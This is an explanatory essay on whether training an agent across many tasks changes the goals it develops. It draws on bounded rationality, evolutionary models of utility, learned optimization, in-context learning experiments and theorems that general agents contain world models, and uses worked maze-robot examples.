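# Whether pressure toward general competence changes the goals an optimized agent develops

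## What does it mean for broad training to change an agent's goals?

Evolution, learning and engineers can each optimize an agent for one task or for many. Suppose a designer trains one simulated robot to fetch a coin that is always in the north-east corner of a single maze, and another to do several hundred errands in several hundred mazes, such as fetching the coin, carrying the red block to the door, keeping out of another robot's sight and finding the exit. The second robot can plainly do more. It is harder to tell whether it also pursues different goals, and whether the breadth of its training is the cause, because two robots can behave alike throughout training and still behave differently afterwards.

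### Objective, reward and goal

*Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) treats an agent as a physical thing that perceives and acts, and defines it formally as a function from everything it has perceived so far to its next action. This definition leaves open whether the agent reasons, plans or has a goal.

The designer's objective is the score that decides which agents, or which versions of an agent, survive. A person may set it, or evolution may, in which case the score is reproductive success. In Russell and Subramanian's account, this score defines the designer's problem and lies outside the agent, which can score well without representing it. The reward function is the signal the agent learns from. For the coin robot, the objective might be coins delivered per hour, while the reward function gives one point whenever the gripper closes on a coin and a hundredth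 of a point for each step closer, because deliveries alone would be too rare to learn from. A goal is an outcome that the agent steers toward across varied circumstances.

Varied circumstances distinguish a goal from a habit. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) describe a goal as something that combines with new knowledge to redirect behaviour. For example, a runner who aims to avoid injury starts to stretch after learning that stretching helps. Psychologists test for goals by changing the environment. If a rat has learned to run to water in a maze, and soon stops running to the old spot after the experimenter moves the water, that is evidence of a goal.

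We can apply the same test to the coin robot by moving the coin to the south-west corner and walling off the old route. One possible robot finds its way to the coin. Another finds a sensible detour to the empty north-east corner. A third repeats the old sequence of turns and runs into the wall. Training could have produced any of them, since all three earned the same reward and score while the coin stayed put. The robot that goes to the empty corner is an example of goal misgeneralization, which is the competent pursuit of a goal that matched the intended one only in training.

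The objective can also differ from the reward. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, argue that a written reward function is only evidence of what its designer wants, because the designer wrote it with particular training scenes in mind and the agent will meet others, such as new terrain. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) adds that the designer may observe more than the agent does. For example, the designer of the coin robot can see whether a coin reached the office undamaged, while the robot may sense only its gripper. An agent can also generate its own reward, as in *Subjective functions* (2025), where it picks a target state and receives a reward of 1 only when it reaches that state.

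Some changes to the reward leave the goal unchanged. If the designer gives seven points per coin instead of one and scales every other reward to match, the strategies keep the same ranking. Abel and Ho therefore treat reward numbers as a way to express preferences, but some preferences can't be expressed this way. Suppose a robot passes through two rooms and must turn left in both or right in both. If each turn has its own reward, the two acceptable strategies together earn exactly as much as the two unacceptable ones (left then right, right then left). No choice of numbers can therefore make both acceptable strategies earn more than both unacceptable ones. Abel and Ho report a general theorem that in any finite setting of the standard kind, there is some division of strategies into good and bad that no reward function can express if it depends only on the current situation. Identifying an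 agent's goal with "maximize reward" therefore leaves out some things an agent could steer toward.

Researchers disagree about how far an observer can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour. According to the formal results reviewed in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026), experiments can in principle identify a goal if the agent pursues it optimally and the observer can design the surroundings at will, but inference weakens when the agent's internal picture of the world is wrong. For example, a robot that runs to the old corner may believe that the coin is still there. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) goes further and concludes that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively, whether from behaviour or from internal states. This is a serious problem for certifying that a single system has goal X,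 but a smaller one for comparing the coin robot with the errand robot, because an observer can run both through the same altered mazes and only needs to find a difference between them.

### General competence as an average

A task distribution is the set of tasks an agent is trained or evaluated on, together with how often each occurs. Russell and Subramanian define an agent's value over such a distribution as its average score across environments, weighted by each environment's probability. The coin robot's distribution is a single maze with probability 1.

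The best-known attempt to extend this sum to competence in general comes from the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence* (2007) they surveyed psychologists' definitions of intelligence and condensed them into an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Their formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and the sum covers every environment that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in μ. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes μ, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight. The formula adds up the agent's expected rewards across all these environments, giving simpler ones more weight.

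In a toy case with three environments, descriptions of 3, 5 and 10 bits give weights of 1/8, 1/32 and 1/1024. A specialist that scores a perfect 1 in the 10-bit environment and 0 in the others gets about 0.001 overall. An agent that scores 0.5 in all three gets about 0.079, some eighty times as much. Legg and Hutter's own example of a specialist is Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, which they rank below a simple program that only keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations.

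Nobody can calculate Υ exactly, because no procedure computes K for every environment. The weights can also be challenged. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports judging decisions over a wide range of environments but rejects giving simple ones more weight. Because the weighting is a choice, calling an agent a generalist means little until someone states the tasks and their frequencies.

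A more important limit of the formula, for the question of goals, is that Υ measures only how much reward an agent receives. Legg and Hutter build the reward into the environment and stipulate that the agent's goal is to collect as much of it as possible. This single reward channel lets a tester set any task without having to explain it to the agent. But a robot that seeks coins and a robot that seeks north-east corners earn the same reward whenever the coin is in the north-east corner.

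### Agents with limits

Real agents, animal or artificial, cannot calculate the best action in every situation. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, the economist Herbert Simon (1955) found no evidence that people perform the calculations of classical economic theory in any complex choice. He proposed treating the chooser's own limits as constraints on the problem, alongside facts about the outside world, and called rationality under such limits bounded rationality. For example, someone selling a house may decide that $15,000 is acceptable and take the first offer that reaches it. Chess players do something similar. In two middle-game positions, Simon cut roughly 10^24 possible variations to fewer than 100 by looking only for clearly good continuations.

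Russell and Subramanian made the idea precise enough to prove theorems about. They fix the hardware and the task distribution, then compare every program the hardware can run. A program is bounded-optimal if no other program scores higher on average. An ordinary personal computer can't always find the best possible chess move within tournament time, but at least one of the programs that fit in its memory has the best expected results. Some program therefore always meets the standard.

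Psychologists have adapted this standard to people. The rule of thumb a mind should use, according to Lieder and Griffiths (2020), in *Resource-rational analysis*, is the one that maximizes

expected utility of the result − expected cost of the computation

Resource rationality counts a rule's use of time and mental resources against it, based on what they could have achieved elsewhere. Suppose success is worth 1 and the errand robot can choose its route in two ways. Turning right at every junction succeeds 60% of the time and takes one second of computing. Searching a stored map succeeds 90% of the time and takes six seconds.

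| Cost per second | Turn right | Search the map | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.60 − 0.02 = 0.58 | 0.90 − 0.12 = 0.78 | Search the map |
| 0.06 | 0.60 − 0.06 = 0.54 | 0.90 − 0.36 = 0.54 | Neither |
| 0.10 | 0.60 − 0.10 = 0.50 | 0.90 − 0.60 = 0.30 | Turn right |

The robot's goal is the same in every row. Only the penalty for each second has changed, as it might when other errands are waiting. An observer who saw the robot stop consulting its map and miss more targets could easily conclude that it had stopped caring about the targets. Limits on computation can therefore look like a change of goal. The later arguments about whether they can also cause one depend on distinguishing an apparent change from a real one.

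None of this requires the agent to work out the trade-off. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on *Bounded Rationality* explains that many economists model people as if they solved an optimization problem under constraints, while Simon wanted to know what procedure people follow. Lieder and Griffiths argue that evolution, development and learning have already mostly solved the problem, so people only have to apply a simple rule. They offer resource rationality as a method for producing testable models, and they cite a case where people miss the optimum by gathering too much evidence before making simple perceptual judgments. Predictions for limited agents therefore describe the behavior that selection favors, which a particular agent may not have reached.

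### What could change

Broad training might alter an agent's final goals, the outcomes it pursues for their own sake. The coin robot's final goal might become coins or corners. The candidates are less obvious for the errand robot. If each errand arrives as an instruction, its final goal could be whatever the current instruction names, or something that persists from one errand to the next, such as a high score. Either goal would have led to the same behavior on every errand it had done.

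Training might instead leave final goals alone and alter instrumental tendencies, which are dispositions to seek things that usually help with other ends, such as information, resources and open options. In *Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents*, Stooke, Mahajan and colleagues (2021) at DeepMind trained agents on a very wide range of games in simulated three-dimensional worlds. They observed an agent that sought out another player to gather information about that player, whatever the agent's own goal was. A habit that serves many ends can look like an end in itself. To tell the two apart, an experimenter can apply the water-in-the-maze test to the means, by letting the agent know in advance where the other player is or making that knowledge useless, and then checking whether the agent still goes to look.

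An agent's ranking of competing demands might change while its goals and tendencies stay the same. Two robots may both deliver parcels, protect fragile goods and save battery charge, yet differ over which to sacrifice when they can't do all three. A single utility scale settles every such conflict in advance. Simon doubted that choosers always have one, and allowed for pay-offs with several components that can't be measured on a common scale. Engineers sometimes deliberately design systems without a single scale. For example, the Stanford Encyclopedia describes classifiers that maximize accuracy while only keeping false alarms and running time within set levels. Differences in ranking appear only when demands conflict, so a test that never forces a choice between the parcel and the battery will miss them.

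### Many mazes or many errands

The coin robot trained on one errand in one maze, while the errand robot trained on hundreds of errands in hundreds of mazes. Their training therefore differs in both environment variety and goal variety. Environment variety means training in many surroundings with the same objective, and goal variety means training on many objectives. Separating their effects takes four robots, one for each combination of one or many mazes with one or many errands.

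| | One errand | Many errands |
|---|---|---|
| **One maze** | Fetch the coin, same layout every time | Coin, block, exit and the rest, same layout every time |
| **Many mazes** | Fetch the coin, new layout and new coin position each time | Any errand in any layout |

Reinforcement learning, the study of agents that learn from reward, has a standard formalism that covers all four cells. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes each training episode as having a context that stays constant throughout the episode and can determine the starting position, the physics, what the agent sees and the reward. Environment variety changes the context but not the reward function. In *Dynamics-Aligned Latent Imagination in Contextual World Models for Zero-Shot Generalization* (2025), for instance, properties such as gravity and friction vary between contexts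 while the reward function stays fixed. A self-driving car faces both kinds of variety, since the weather and streets change and so does the destination.

Stooke and colleagues' training environment separates goals from the other parts of a task. Each task consists of a world (terrain, objects and starting positions), a game that gives each player a goal, and the other players' strategies. Goals are combinations of simple relations, such as holding a purple sphere or standing near a yellow one, and each player can see its own goal. They contrast this with earlier game-playing agents, which faced new maps and opponents but had the same goals in training and testing.

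Environment variety should affect an agent's final goals, while goal variety should affect its instrumental tendencies and its ability to take up a goal from an instruction. Once the coin turns up in a different corner of each maze, a robot that heads north-east loses reward, so training works against corner-seeking and favours the outcome that the reward tracks everywhere. When the errands vary too, no single outcome is always rewarded, because a coin earns reward only when the errand calls for one. But knowing the layout, keeping the battery charged and not getting trapped help on nearly every errand. These are expectations from the structure of the training, and an experiment that varies mazes and errands together cannot confirm either of them. Legg and Hutter's sum does not separate the two kinds of variety either, because each environment in it carries its own reward, so a new maze and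 a new errand are both just another μ.

### What to hold fixed

Even a comparison of all four robots can mislead if they differ in something besides variety.

Total training is the hardest of these to equalise. In Procgen, a suite of computer-generated games that the generalisation survey uses as its running example, an agent typically trains for 25 million steps on 200 levels of a game, or 125,000 steps per level on average. An agent that spends the same budget on a single level practises that level 200 times as much, and may acquire ingrained habits for that reason alone. Giving the 200-level agent equal practice on every level would take 5 billion steps, but it would then have 200 times as much total experience as the single-level agent.

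Model size matters because bounded optimality is relative to hardware. A network that has to perform hundreds of tasks has less capacity for each than a network of the same size that performs one. Giving the generalist a larger network to compensate also changes the limit whose effects the theory describes, so experiments need to test both specialists and generalists at several sizes.

Longer tasks leave more room for instrumental steps. Legg and Hutter illustrate discounting, which means counting later rewards for less, with an agent that values each reward at 95% of what it would be worth one step earlier. Such an agent plans about 20 steps ahead, and a reward 30 steps away keeps only about a fifth of its value. A detour to pick up a key is rarely worthwhile in a ten-step errand but often is in a thousand-step one. If the errand robot's tasks also get longer, their variety may have nothing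 to do with its preference for keys.

Differences in final skill make it hard to compare agents' goals, because an agent that is bad at pursuing a goal can look like one that doesn't have it. A robot that wanders past the coin may not have the goal of reaching it, or may just steer badly. *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models* (2025) partly corrects for this by comparing an agent's performance with what it could have achieved by making full use of its measured abilities. A score of 1 means full use and 0 means random performance. A model that is poor at measuring blocks will not build the tallest tower, but it can still score 1 if it does the best its measurements allow. The correction depends on an accurate estimate of the agent's abilities, and a score above 1 is a sign that the estimate was wrong.

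A generalist robot tends to need more training than a specialist to become equally good at the specialist's task, so the two usually can't be matched on both total training and final skill. Researchers can instead compare them twice in mazes neither has seen, once after equal training and once at equal skill on the coin errand. A difference that appears in only one comparison may come from practice or from ability. If it appears in both, with network size and errand length also matched, the variety of training becomes the more likely explanation.

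## Why would variety favour having goals over fixed responses?

The errand robot could do its job without any goals if its designer gave it a table listing what to do next in every situation for every errand. It could instead store where each action leads and what each errand is meant to achieve, and work out its moves from those. The simplest argument that variety favours goals compares how much each design must store.

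### Storing answers or working them out

Suppose the robot can find itself in 100 situations and can have any of 50 objectives. A table needs 5,000 entries, one for every pair. A world model plus a list of objectives needs roughly 150, one for each situation and one for each objective. Adding a fifty-first objective adds 100 entries to the table and one to the list.

With a single objective the saving disappears, since the table needs 100 entries and the model and list need 101. The comparison gets worse for the model if it has to record the result of every available move. With four moves in each situation, the numbers are:

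| Objectives | Table of responses | Model plus list of objectives |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 401 |
| 4 | 400 | 404 |
| 5 | 500 | 405 |
| 50 | 5,000 | 450 |

The storage saving comes from variety in goals. Ten mazes with one objective need 1,000 stored responses, but they also need a model ten times as large. Variety in environments saves storage only if the robot can see a new maze's layout and build its model when it encounters the maze.

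The economist Arthur Robson applies similar arithmetic to preferences in *The Biological Basis of Economic Behavior* (2001). He imagines an individual that meets N possible goods two at a time and should always take the one that does more for its reproductive success. Covering each pair separately requires N(N − 1)/2 rules. Giving each good a utility, a number for how strongly the individual prefers it, requires only N numbers, plus a fixed amount of machinery to compare them. If each rule or number takes one unit of resources and the machinery takes 500, pairwise rules need fewer resources for 10 goods (45 units against 510), and utilities need fewer for 100 (600 against 4,950). Utilities work only if the best choices form a consistent ranking. If the best choice were A over B, B over C and C over A, no set of numbers could represent it.

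A full table, however, is the most wasteful kind of fixed response. A robot on an open floor could follow the single rule "move toward the requested object", which works for every fetching errand without a map or planning. The rule fails once walls are in the way. The storage argument is therefore a reason to avoid storing separate answers, and planning toward a goal is only one way to do so.

Philosophers have asked the same question about animals. In *The benefits of rule following*, Schulz contrasts drive-based organisms, which react by reflex, with desire-based ones, which consult an explicit representation of what they ought to do. Schulz argues that consulting such a representation benefits an organism when one general rule can replace many separate reflexes.

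### How selection could produce preferences

Robson's main argument concerns novelty. In *Why Would Nature Give Individuals Utility Functions?* (2001), he models an individual that repeatedly chooses between two gambles with unknown odds. Each gamble yields food at varying rates, but the relation between food and offspring stays the same.

Selection acts on different types of individual. One type inherits its choice of gamble, while another inherits a utility function over food and a simple learning rule. Vromen describes this rule in *Why the Economic Conception of Human Behaviour Might Lack a Biological Basis*. The individual first alternates between the gambles and keeps a running total of how much more utility one has given than the other. Once the difference passes a preset size, it sticks with the gamble that has given more. Robson proves that this rule achieves the evolutionary optimum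 whatever the odds, provided that utility matches the rate at which food produces offspring. He also proves a converse: any rule that is optimal for all odds must choose as if it had that utility function. The converse concerns only behaviour, so an animal could satisfy it without representing utilities in its brain.

Suppose an animal finds berries 60% of the time in one valley and 30% of the time in another. If the same valley is better in every generation, an inherited habit of going there succeeds 60% of the time, and learning cannot improve on it. If the better valley changes at random between generations, the habit succeeds 45% of the time on average. An animal that likes berries and can learn which valley has more still succeeds 60% of the time, minus whatever it loses while learning.

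Robson and Robalino (2025), in *Biological Foundations of Economic Behavior*, state the condition more generally for an animal that divides its time among several foods and places. If the odds of finding food have stayed the same for long enough, selection can fix both what the animal looks for and where. If the odds change too quickly for that but the animal can observe them, selection does better by fixing how much the animal values each food and letting it decide what to look for and where. Variety therefore favours goals only when the best way to reach an outcome varies while the value of that outcome stays stable. If berries were poisonous in every other generation, an inherited liking for them would be no more useful than an inherited habit. In the terms used for the robots, this is environment variety with a single objective, so it supports a few stable goals rather than a readiness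 to adopt new ones.

The objective in these models is offspring, yet the animal ends up wanting food. Robson attributes this to an individual having too few offspring to learn from. Robson and Robalino give an example in which option A produces one offspring with probability 1/3 and two with probability 2/3, while B has the opposite odds. An individual that tries each once and then commits to whichever produced more, choosing at random if they tie, picks B a third of the time. Its committed choice yields 14/9 offspring on average, compared with 5/3 for an individual born preferring A. If the two types started in equal numbers and this difference held in every generation, those born preferring A would outnumber the learners about two to one after ten generations. An inherited preference reflects the experience of many ancestors, which is more than any individual could gather in one lifetime.

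Animals can do the learning that the model requires. Robson cites a 1978 experiment by Krebs, Kacelnik and Taylor in which great tits, given two feeding options with unknown odds, gave up some immediate food to gain information and came within 5% of the best possible payoff. But these birds already wanted food, so the experiment doesn't show how that desire arose.

Vromen argues that keeping a running total takes memory, and that an animal with a cruder rule, such as switching whenever the last result was disappointing, might go back and forth forever. In Vromen's view, Robson's comparison therefore explains why sophisticated learning evolved but takes the utilities for granted. Vromen also finds no evidence that our ancestors ever competed with automata whose choices were genetically fixed, and notes that genes can bias what and how an animal learns, a possibility between Robson's two types.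 These objections weaken the model as an account of evolutionary history, but they don't refute the claim that, among creatures that can learn, a stable preference beats a fixed choice when the best means keep changing.

### Why the means become valuable

An animal that understood perfectly how its actions affect reproduction could want offspring and nothing else. Samuelson and Swinkels (2006), in *Information, evolution and utility*, show why an imperfectly informed one should also value things along the way. Their agent can accept or reject an option, such as eating some food that is risky to reach. Success, meaning survival long enough to reproduce, has probability p if it accepts and q if it rejects. The agent gets a utility of 1 from success and a utility of y from the act of accepting. It estimates the difference p − q from noisy signals, and it accepts when

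y + estimated difference > 0

Selection adjusts y, and the best value makes the agent undecided exactly when accepting and rejecting are equally good on average, given its signals. If the agent reads its signals correctly at that point, the best y is zero, and eating needs no appeal of its own.

In one of their examples, p varies evenly between 0 and 1 and the agent sees it exactly. The true q is always 1/3, but the agent's impression of q is pure noise, also spread evenly between 0 and 1. The success rates work out as follows:

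| Agent | When it eats | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Places no value on eating (y = 0) | p exceeds its impression of q | 50.0% |
| Places some value on eating (y = 1/3) | p + 1/3 exceeds its impression of q | 52.5% |
| Places great value on eating (y = 1) | Always | 50.0% |
| Knows q, places no value on eating | p exceeds 1/3 | 55.6% |

A moderate appetite recovers nearly half of what the agent loses through ignorance. Selection can also change an appetite more easily than it can supply the missing knowledge. Samuelson and Swinkels point out that a mutation can make an animal like carrots a little more, whereas giving it an understanding of vitamin A would take far more trial and error.

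Variety matters because the agent is assumed to use one rule to turn all its signals into beliefs. For any such rule, y = 0 is best at only one value of q. If q differs between kinds of situation, an agent that faces many kinds will therefore usually do better with some appetites and aversions. The assumption is strong, but it is defended as a simple stand-in for the fact that no mind can tailor its reasoning to every situation. Without it the result no longer holds, because an agent that formed the right beliefs everywhere would need to value only success. On this account, broad training should produce attachments to means only where the agent's world model remains poor.

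By the same reasoning, an agent's priorities can depend on what is in front of it. Suppose people judge the dangers of a hunt fairly well but are bad at judging whether they can safely skip a meal. A strong taste for steak would send them hunting on dangerous days, and a weak taste would make them pass up a steak that was already cooked. Samuelson and Swinkels show that selection can improve on both with a moderate taste for steak plus discomfort at leaving a visible one uneaten. Such a person weighs steak against safety differently at the table and at the start of a hunt, although survival matters equally in both places.

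### Search learned in training

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) makes a parallel argument about machine learning. Training searches through possible programs for one that scores well. The program it finds may be a collection of rules of thumb, or it may itself search through possible actions for those that best meet some objective. The paper calls the second kind a mesa-optimizer.

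Their model treats training as a budget of P bits, where each bit halves the set of strategies still under consideration. Training spends f(x) bits on building a program that can do x bits of searching for itself each time it runs. The remaining bits go into tuning responses to N kinds of environment, each of which needs a completely different strategy, so the tuning is divided N ways. Each environment then gets

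(P − f(x))/N + x

bits in total, and the best design chooses x to make this as large as possible. For illustration, let P be 1,000 and f(x) be x²:

| Kinds of environment (N) | Search at run time (x) | Tuning per environment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 999.75 | 1,000.25 |
| 10 | 5 | 97.5 | 102.5 |
| 50 | 25 | 7.5 | 32.5 |

Search supplies almost none of the total when there is one environment and about three quarters when there are fifty. Hubinger and colleagues call this a toy model, and its most doubtful assumption is that the environments have nothing in common. If one rule of thumb works in all fifty, training can tune it once, and search has less of an advantage.

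Another argument, based on compression, does not require many environments. A list of the turns through one long, complicated maze may take up more space than a general program for finding paths. Training that favours short programs could then produce a general maze solver, even from experience of only one maze.

Search also takes time at every decision, while a stored response has to be worked out only once, in training. Hubinger and colleagues raise this objection themselves and expect that a penalty on running time would favour precomputed rules. Suppose that, for the errand robot, looking up a response takes 1 step of computing, planning takes 20, and storing an entry counts as 10. With 50 objectives, the table needs 50,000 steps for storage plus 1 per decision, while the planner needs 4,500 plus 20 per decision. The planner needs fewer steps in total if the robot makes fewer than about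 2,400 decisions in its life, and the table needs fewer after that. With one objective, the table needs fewer from the start.

When some errands are much more common than others, the robot can combine stored responses with planning. If one errand makes up 90% of its decisions, it can store 100 responses for that errand and plan the others. It then needs 550 entries and an average of 2.9 steps per decision. An experimenter who moved the target of the common errand would see the robot run to the old place and might conclude that it had no goals, although the same robot would find a new route on a rare errand.

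Time pressure can also affect a search's objective. Hubinger and colleagues suggest that training may reduce the computation a program needs by giving it an objective made of useful stand-ins. People, for example, care directly about food, resources, community and mating, so they do not have to work out at each meal how eating will help spread their genes. Samuelson and Swinkels reach a similar result, but their reason for valuing the means is bad information rather than slow inference. Neither argument guarantees that the stand-ins will match the designer's objective in new surroundings.

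### Memorizing tasks or learning a method

The cleanest experiments on variety and stored answers train transformers, the type of neural network behind language models, to predict numbers. These experiments can show when training replaces a store of particular tasks with a general method. They don't involve goals, because the network's predictions don't affect what it sees next, which leaves it no outcome to steer toward.

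Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, defined each task by eight hidden weights. Each output was the weighted sum of the input's values, plus a little noise. The network saw up to 16 examples and had to predict each output from the examples before it. One ideal method is to memorize the training tasks, check which of them fit the examples, and predict from those. The other is a standard statistical technique called ridge regression, which estimates the eight weights afresh and so can handle tasks the network has never seen.

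With up to about 64 training tasks, the networks behaved like the memorizer and did badly on new tasks. With more, their predictions moved toward ridge regression. The researchers located a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks by giving the networks more examples of each task. The extra examples pushed the networks toward memorization below the threshold and toward the general method above it. Without this check, the difference might have been explained by less practice on each task, since 128 million training sequences provide 2 million for each of 64 tasks but only about 3,900 for each of 32,768.

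Memorization would have given a slightly better training score at every finite number of tasks, yet the networks above the threshold learned the general method. Limited capacity is a plausible reason, since memorizing 32,768 tasks means storing about 262,000 hidden numbers, and ridge regression needs none of them. Consistent with this, Raventós and colleagues found that larger networks needed more tasks before they generalized, and that a stronger penalty on large connection weights lowered the threshold. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) reports the same two regimes in networks trained on sequences of symbols, where each task is a set of probabilities for which symbol follows which, so the pattern is not limited to regression.

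In these experiments the set of tasks stayed the same throughout training. Effiezal Aswadi, Britton and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Task Diversity*, let it change, either by making every task drift a little at each step or by replacing tasks at random moments. When the tasks changed faster, networks switched to the general method with fewer simultaneous tasks. With 32 tasks, networks memorized when the tasks stayed fixed or drifted slowly, and moved toward ridge regression when the drift was ten or more times as fast. The networks that memorized kept updating what they had stored to match the current tasks, for hundreds of thousands of steps.

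The total number of tasks seen cannot explain this, because many networks went on memorizing after they had met more tasks than the threshold for a fixed set. Effiezal Aswadi and colleagues leave two explanations open. A network may respond to the variety of tasks in its recent training, having forgotten the earlier ones. Or training may favour a general method because it can keep strengthening that method as tasks change, whereas it has to rebuild memorized answers. Faster change increases both the recent variety and the amount of rebuilding, so their experiments cannot separate the two explanations. They propose cycling through a fixed pool of tasks, which would keep the current set changing while capping the number of different tasks.

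## What must a broadly competent agent contain, and is a goal part of it?

A world model and a list of objectives can save storage, but that does not make either necessary. The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour needs no internal model, because an agent can keep observing the world directly. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues proved that an agent that does well on enough different goals must have one. Anyone who can query such an agent can work out from its choices how its surroundings behave.

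### Reading a world model off choices

The theorem concerns an agent in a world with finitely many states. The agent always sees which state it is in, each action leads to the next state with fixed probabilities, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is either an ordered list of sub-goals, such as reaching a door, pushing it and then reaching the exit, or a choice between several such lists. Its depth is the number of sub-goals in the longest list. The agent receives a goal and the history so far, and chooses its next action.

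Regret measures how far the agent falls short of the best possible success rate, as a fraction of that rate. If the best possible agent would complete an errand 80% of the time and this one completes it 72% of the time, its regret is 0.1. Richens and colleagues assume that regret never exceeds some level δ on any goal up to depth n, but they assume nothing about the agent's design or training.

Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes, and an experimenter who doesn't know this number wants to learn it from the errand robot's behavior. The experimenter gives the robot a goal that it can meet in either of two ways. It can beep first and then have the door open at most k times in ten pushes, or flash its light first and then have the door open more than k times. The robot can't influence how often the door opens, so it can only choose which way to try, and its first action reveals that choice.

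| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.97 | Flash |
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | Flash |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | Flash |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | Beep |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | Beep |

As the experimenter raises k, an optimal robot switches from flashing to beeping at k = 3. To estimate the probability, the experimenter subtracts a half from the switch point and divides by the number of pushes, which gives 2.5/10 = 0.25. With 100 pushes, the robot switches at k = 30 and the estimate is 0.295. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and outcome recovers the whole table of probabilities.

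An imperfect robot may switch in the wrong place. If it beeps at k = 2, it succeeds 38% of the time instead of a possible 62%, a regret of 0.38. A regret limit of 0.2 rules out this mistake, but a limit of 0.4 permits it, and the estimate drops to 0.15.

### How accurate the model must be

For a true probability p, the general bound on the error is

√( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

Each push adds two sub-goals, one for getting to the door and pushing it and one for the result, and the opening signal adds one more, so a hundred pushes make a goal of depth 201. For the stiff door and an optimal robot, the bound is about 0.046. A robot with a regret of 0.9, which achieves only a tenth of the best possible success rate, has the same bound if it keeps up that rate on goals with 1,000 pushes. Even an agent that usually fails at long goals therefore needs an accurate model to succeed as often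 as it does.

Rare events are an exception. If the door jams once in a thousand pushes, the bound for an optimal robot over 100 pushes is about 0.003, three times the true probability of a jam. The robot could treat jamming as impossible and still meet the theorem's conditions.

The requirement disappears for short-sighted goals, those the agent must achieve with its next action. To choose well between two doors, a robot only has to know which is more likely to open. It pushes the left door whether the chances are 90% and 60% or 2% and 1%. Richens and colleagues prove that no procedure can extract any information about a given probability from an agent that is optimal only at such goals. Their proof considers a world in which every action has the same effects, so any choice is optimal and the agent's choices are compatible with any probability.

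A specialist faces a weaker requirement than a generalist, even when its task is long. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, worked out how much an observer learns about an unknown world from the best policy for one fixed reward. With n states and m actions, the observer learns exactly n log₂ m bits, provided the reward differs between at least two states and the observer starts with no reason to expect one world more than another. For 100 states and four moves, that is 200 bits, just enough to record one move per state. A full description of such a world, in which any move can have uncertain results, takes 39,600 separate probabilities.

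The theorem of Richens and colleagues varies an agent's goals within a single world. They compare it with Richens and Everitt's earlier theorem that an agent must have learned what causes what if it adapts to enough changes in its environment. Adapting to these changes takes strictly more knowledge than pursuing varied goals in one world. Suppose a lamp above a door turns green at the moment the door unlocks. For any errand in that building, a robot only needs to know that the two go together. If an electrician rewires the lamp, the robot also needs to know whether the lock controlled the lamp or the other way around.

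Both theorems prove that the agent has certain information, but not what form it takes or whether the agent plans with it. A gigantic table with the right response to every goal would contain the same information, so we still need the earlier argument about storage to explain why an agent would have something more compact. Richens and colleagues also tested their extraction method in random worlds with 20 states and five actions. As the agents' experience rose from 500 steps to 10,000, the average error for goals of depth 50 fell from 0.157 to 0.034, although the agents failed completely on some goals. But the researchers had built these agents around an explicit model, so the experiment shows that the extraction works, not that an agent without a built-in model would acquire one.

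### Competence on average

A single badly handled errand is enough to break the assumption that regret is low on every goal. Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that regret is low on average over the either-or goals, and lets the agent choose at random. With n now standing for the number of attempts and δ for average regret, the average error in the recovered probabilities is at most

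t/√n + δ/c, plus a term of order 1/n

where t = √((1 + 2γ)/(1 − 2γ)) and c = 4γ/(1 + 2γ). The number γ, which lies between 0 and 1/2, marks the line between close bets and clear ones, and whoever applies the theorem can choose it.

At γ = 0.25, a bet is clear if the better branch would succeed at least 75% of the time. The worse branch then succeeds at most 25% of the time, so choosing it loses at least two thirds of the best success rate, which is the value of c. If regret averages 0.02, the agent can therefore choose the worse branch of a clear bet in at most 0.02/0.667 = 0.03 of its choices. A wrong choice on a close bet adds less regret, so low regret constrains those choices less. The term t/√n accounts for close bets by bounding how many values of k can produce one. With n = 400 and t = √3, it is about 1.73/20, or 0.087. The average error is then at most about 0.117, plus the term of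 order 1/400.

| Attempts (n) | t/√n | δ/c | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.73 | 0.03 | 1.76 |
| 100 | 0.173 | 0.03 | 0.203 |
| 400 | 0.087 | 0.03 | 0.117 |
| 10,000 | 0.017 | 0.03 | 0.047 |

With one attempt, the bound is larger than 1, so it excludes nothing. A single push can reveal only whether the door opens more than half the time. With more attempts, the first term shrinks but the second stays the same, because an agent can do well on average while knowing nothing about a few doors. In the worst-case theorem, by contrast, the error caused by a small regret shrinks as goals get longer.

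The average is also taken over the probe goals, and it counts every transition equally. A robot with low average regret on ordinary errands could do badly on questions about doors it never uses. Nayebi accepts this and notes that no theorem of this type can show that an agent must distinguish situations its goals never test.

### Memory and changing conditions

An agent that sees only part of the world's state must also remember. Suppose a corridor looks the same whether or not the robot has already oiled the door at the far end, and an experimenter asks the robot to bet on whether the door will open. The door opens with probability 75% if the robot has oiled it and 25% if it hasn't. If the robot's memory is identical in the two cases, it bets "yes" with the same probability q in both. Its regret is then (1 − q) × 2/3 if it has oiled the door and q × 2/3 if it hasn't, which averages 1/3 for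 any q.

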